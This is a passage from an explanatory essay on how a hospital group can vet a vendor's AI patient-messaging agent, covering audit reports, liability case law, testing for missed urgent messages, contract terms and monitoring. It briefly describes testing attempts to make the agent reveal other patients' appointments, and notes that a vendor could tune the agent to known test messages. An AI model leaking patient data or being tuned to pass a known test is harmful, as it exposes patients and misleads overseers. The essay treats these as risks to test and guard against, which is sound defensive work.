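Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees for the previous twelve months. If the group pays $150,000 a year, it could recover at most 7.5 per cent of its loss. Customers can often negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, but a vendor with sixty employees may not have enough money to pay it.

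A claim against the accountant is harder, because the accountant's contract is with the vendor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for mere carelessness to everyone who relied on their work. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many American courts now allow claims from a limited group that the accountant knew would rely on the work. This may be partly why Schellman names the intended readers of its reports, though a court might not consider thousands of prospective customers a limited group.

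Banks have tried to hold card-payment assessors liable after breaches. After the CardSystems breach, Merrick Bank sued Savvis, the assessor's new owner, for negligence and negligent misrepresentation. Merrick had an unusually good case because it had insisted on the assessment. No court seems to have published a ruling on whether Savvis was liable.

The suit over Target's data breach ended much faster. In March 2014, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and the security firm Trustwave, which they described as Target's assessor. Trustwave's chief executive replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to the firm and that Trustwave did not monitor Target's network. Both banks dropped the suit within about ten days. Target later paid banks tens of millions of dollars in settlements.

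Two suits can't settle the law, but they give a deployer little reason to expect an assessor to cover its losses. To claim negligent misrepresentation, a customer must also normally show that it relied on the statement, which is difficult if it never opened the report.

### How buyers use the reports

There is little public evidence on whether anyone reads SOC 2 reports. Companies that sell software for reviewing the reports often say that nobody does, and they may be right, but they profit from that belief.

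The UK government's 2025 survey of cyber breaches found that about one business in seven reviewed the risks from its immediate suppliers. The survey covers many small firms that would never receive a SOC 2 report, and "reviewed" could mean anything from a site visit to a short email. Still, the result suggests that careful reading of such reports is unusual among businesses as a whole.

DeepDelver's account of customers who ticked a box is first-hand, but it comes from one vendor. Another clue is that all 259 Type 2 reports in the Delve leak had the same odd conclusion about cyber insurance. If ten customers received each report and one in a hundred of them objected to that conclusion, there would have been about 26 objections. None seems to have become public before the leak, though customers may have objected privately, or noticed and not cared.

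A vendor that shares its reports through an online portal could provide much better evidence, because the portal can record how many customers opened a report and how long they spent on it.

### Start with the harms

With a week to review the folder, the compliance officer would do better to list what could go badly wrong and look for a document about each item than to read from the top. A European bank similarly has to identify its key controls for itself.

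| Serious harm | Document most likely to help | What remains for the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overlooks an urgent symptom | An AIUC-1 certificate, if the vendor listed this risk | Test the agent on real messages |
| A stranger gets the agent to reveal appointments | An AIUC-1 certificate; possibly the SOC 2 report | Try it, and limit what the agent can open |
| A former engineer reads patients' messages | The vendor's SOC 2 report | Read the tests and exceptions |
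| The model company keeps messages too long | The model company's SOC 2 report and contract | Ask the vendor to show the deletion setting |
| The agent moves the wrong patient's appointment | An AIUC-1 certificate, if testers used the booking tool | Test it on a copy of the calendar |
| The agent stops working on a Monday morning | The SOC 2 report, if it covers availability | Decide who reads the messages instead |

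The vendor sent no AIUC-1 certificate and nothing about the model company, so its three documents help for certain with only one row, the row about the former engineer, and perhaps with two more. Writing the list takes a day at most. A nurse should help, because an accountant or a lawyer may not think of the tight chest.

### Read the documents with the list in hand

The compliance officer can check whether the description in the SOC 2 report includes the agent, when the audit period ended, which exceptions concern patients' data, and which suppliers the managers carved out. For the ISO 42001 certificate, the officer can check the scope and ask for the statement of applicability. This takes perhaps a day, or two for somebody who hasn't done it before.

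Checking the issuer takes less than an hour. American state boards publish accountants' licences, and the AICPA publishes peer review results for many firms. The compliance officer should also phone the accounting firm, using a number from the firm's own website, and ask whether it issued this report for these dates. Such a call might have exposed the Delve report that mixed up two audit firms.

If the report doesn't cover the agent, the vendor may have a good reason, such as launching the agent after the report's period ended. The group can still buy the agent, but it should treat that part of its list as unchecked.

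### Do the hospital's own part

The complementary controls come next because they don't depend on the vendor's cooperation. The group can give each one a named owner and a date. For this agent, the important ones are probably closing old staff accounts, requiring multifactor authentication, and having somebody watch for alerts at night.

The group also controls what the agent can access. If the agent needs only the calendar and the current message, it shouldn't have access to ten years of medical records. Restricting access limits the damage from a theft like the one at Drift, whoever is to blame. Nobody else can do this work for the group, but an administrator should be able to do most of it in two or three days.

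### Test the agent on the hospital's old messages

A random sample of past messages is a poor way to test for the most serious harm. If the group receives 40,000 messages a year and 400 of them are urgent, a random sample of 100 would contain about one urgent message.

The staff can find more cases by searching for patients who went to the emergency department within two days of sending a message. Two nurses then separately mark which of those messages should have led to an alert. This method misses patients who were in danger but stayed at home, so the nurses should add some cases of their own, including a message from a woman who mentions her tight chest while asking to move an appointment.

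Suppose the group collects 100 urgent messages, removes the names and sends them to a test copy of the agent, which misses eight. At 95 per cent confidence, the true miss rate for messages like these is between about 3.5 and 15 per cent, which would be 14 to 61 missed messages a year. Even the lower figure is a good reason to keep nurses reading the messages. Sending each message three times would show how much the agent's decisions vary, but it would be less informative than sending 300 different messages.

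The same session can include twenty attempts to get details of another patient's appointment and a few requests from two patients with the same name. The group should decide beforehand what result would stop the purchase, because eight misses may seem acceptable once somebody has announced the launch date. The whole test might take 60 hours, including the nurses' time.

### Put notice of changes and incidents in the contract

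The test results apply only to the version the group tested, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice, say 14 days, before it changes the model, the agent's standing instructions or its tools. An exception for urgent security repairs is reasonable if the vendor reports them the same day. The vendor can't warn the group about a change that the model company makes without announcing it, but it can promise to use a fixed version of the model where the model company offers one.

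The contract should set its own deadline for reporting incidents. HIPAA allows a vendor up to 60 days after discovering a breach of patient data to tell the hospital, and an attacker with stolen credentials can do a lot of damage in that time. The contract should also require the vendor to report failures of behaviour, because HIPAA's notice rule covers only data breaches, and this hospital group will want to know if the agent misses urgent messages at another hospital.

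European banks' contracts are a good model for two more clauses, the right to ask for a wider audit scope and the right to audit. The group can also ask for a higher limit on liability. It may not get everything, but it has far more bargaining power before it signs than afterwards. This might take a lawyer 20 hours.

### Retest after changes and monitor the agent in use

When the vendor announces a new model, the group can send the same 100 messages again and check which results changed. Suppose the new version catches one message that the old one missed, but misses ten that the old one caught. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.2 per cent of the time. The group would have good grounds to refuse the update or put nurses back on every message. The group should replace some of the messages each year, because the vendor will have seen them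 and could tune the agent to them.

Monitoring can find problems that the test didn't cover. Repeating the emergency department search every month would catch more missed urgent messages than having a nurse reread a random sample of those the agent treated as routine. If the agent misses 32 urgent messages a year, a nurse who rereads 50 routine ones a week will find only about two of them. The monthly search would find 16 if half of the missed patients go to the emergency department within two days.

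Someone can also send a message from an invented patient reporting chest pain once a week, at an unpredictable time, and measure how long a nurse takes to open the alert. This drill tests the agent, the alert tool and the staffing together. A few of the drills should fall on a Sunday evening. If each drill has a one in twenty chance of failing, a year of weekly drills has a 93 per cent chance of revealing the problem. The drill takes a few minutes a week, and nurses find it mildly annoying.

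### What the checks cost and who can share them

These hours are guesses for a hospital group of moderate size.

| Check | Hours in the first year | What other hospitals could share |
|---|---|---|
| List the harms | 8 | All of it |
| Read the documents and check the issuers | 16 | All of it, if the non-disclosure agreements allow |
| Carry out the complementary controls | 24 | Nothing |
| Test the agent | 60 | About half: general cases, but not local rules |
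| Negotiate the contract | 20 | The wording of the clauses |
| Retest after four changes | 40 | About half |
| Monitor the agent | 70 | Reports of what went wrong |

The total is 238 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. If ten hospitals shared all the work they could, each would still need about 153 hours, which is about a third less. Most of the remaining work concerns each hospital's own staff, patients and settings.

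Customers can pool the cost of an audit that few hospitals could afford alone. Under the DORA rules, customers of the same vendor may organise a joint audit or joint security tests, and either do the work themselves or appoint somebody else. If an audit of the hospital group's vendor cost $80,000, twenty customers could pay $4,000 each. They would also choose the auditor and the questions, which removes much of the conflict of interest that arises when a vendor pays for its own audit.

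Some customers will wait for others to organise and pay for the audit, since they would benefit anyway when the vendor fixes what the auditor finds. The vendor also has to agree, though one with sixty employees can't easily refuse twenty of its hospital customers at once. The test must not put other customers at risk, as Rummel points out for banks. If all the hospitals' messages are in one database, the testers should attack a copy that contains invented patients' messages.

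A clinic with three doctors won't be able to spare even 153 hours. It could join a pooled audit if one exists, close its old accounts, give the agent access only to the calendar and run the weekly drill. It could also have a nurse read every incoming message and use the agent only to draft replies. That would save less time than planned, but the clinic wouldn't depend on the agent to notice a message about a tight chest.
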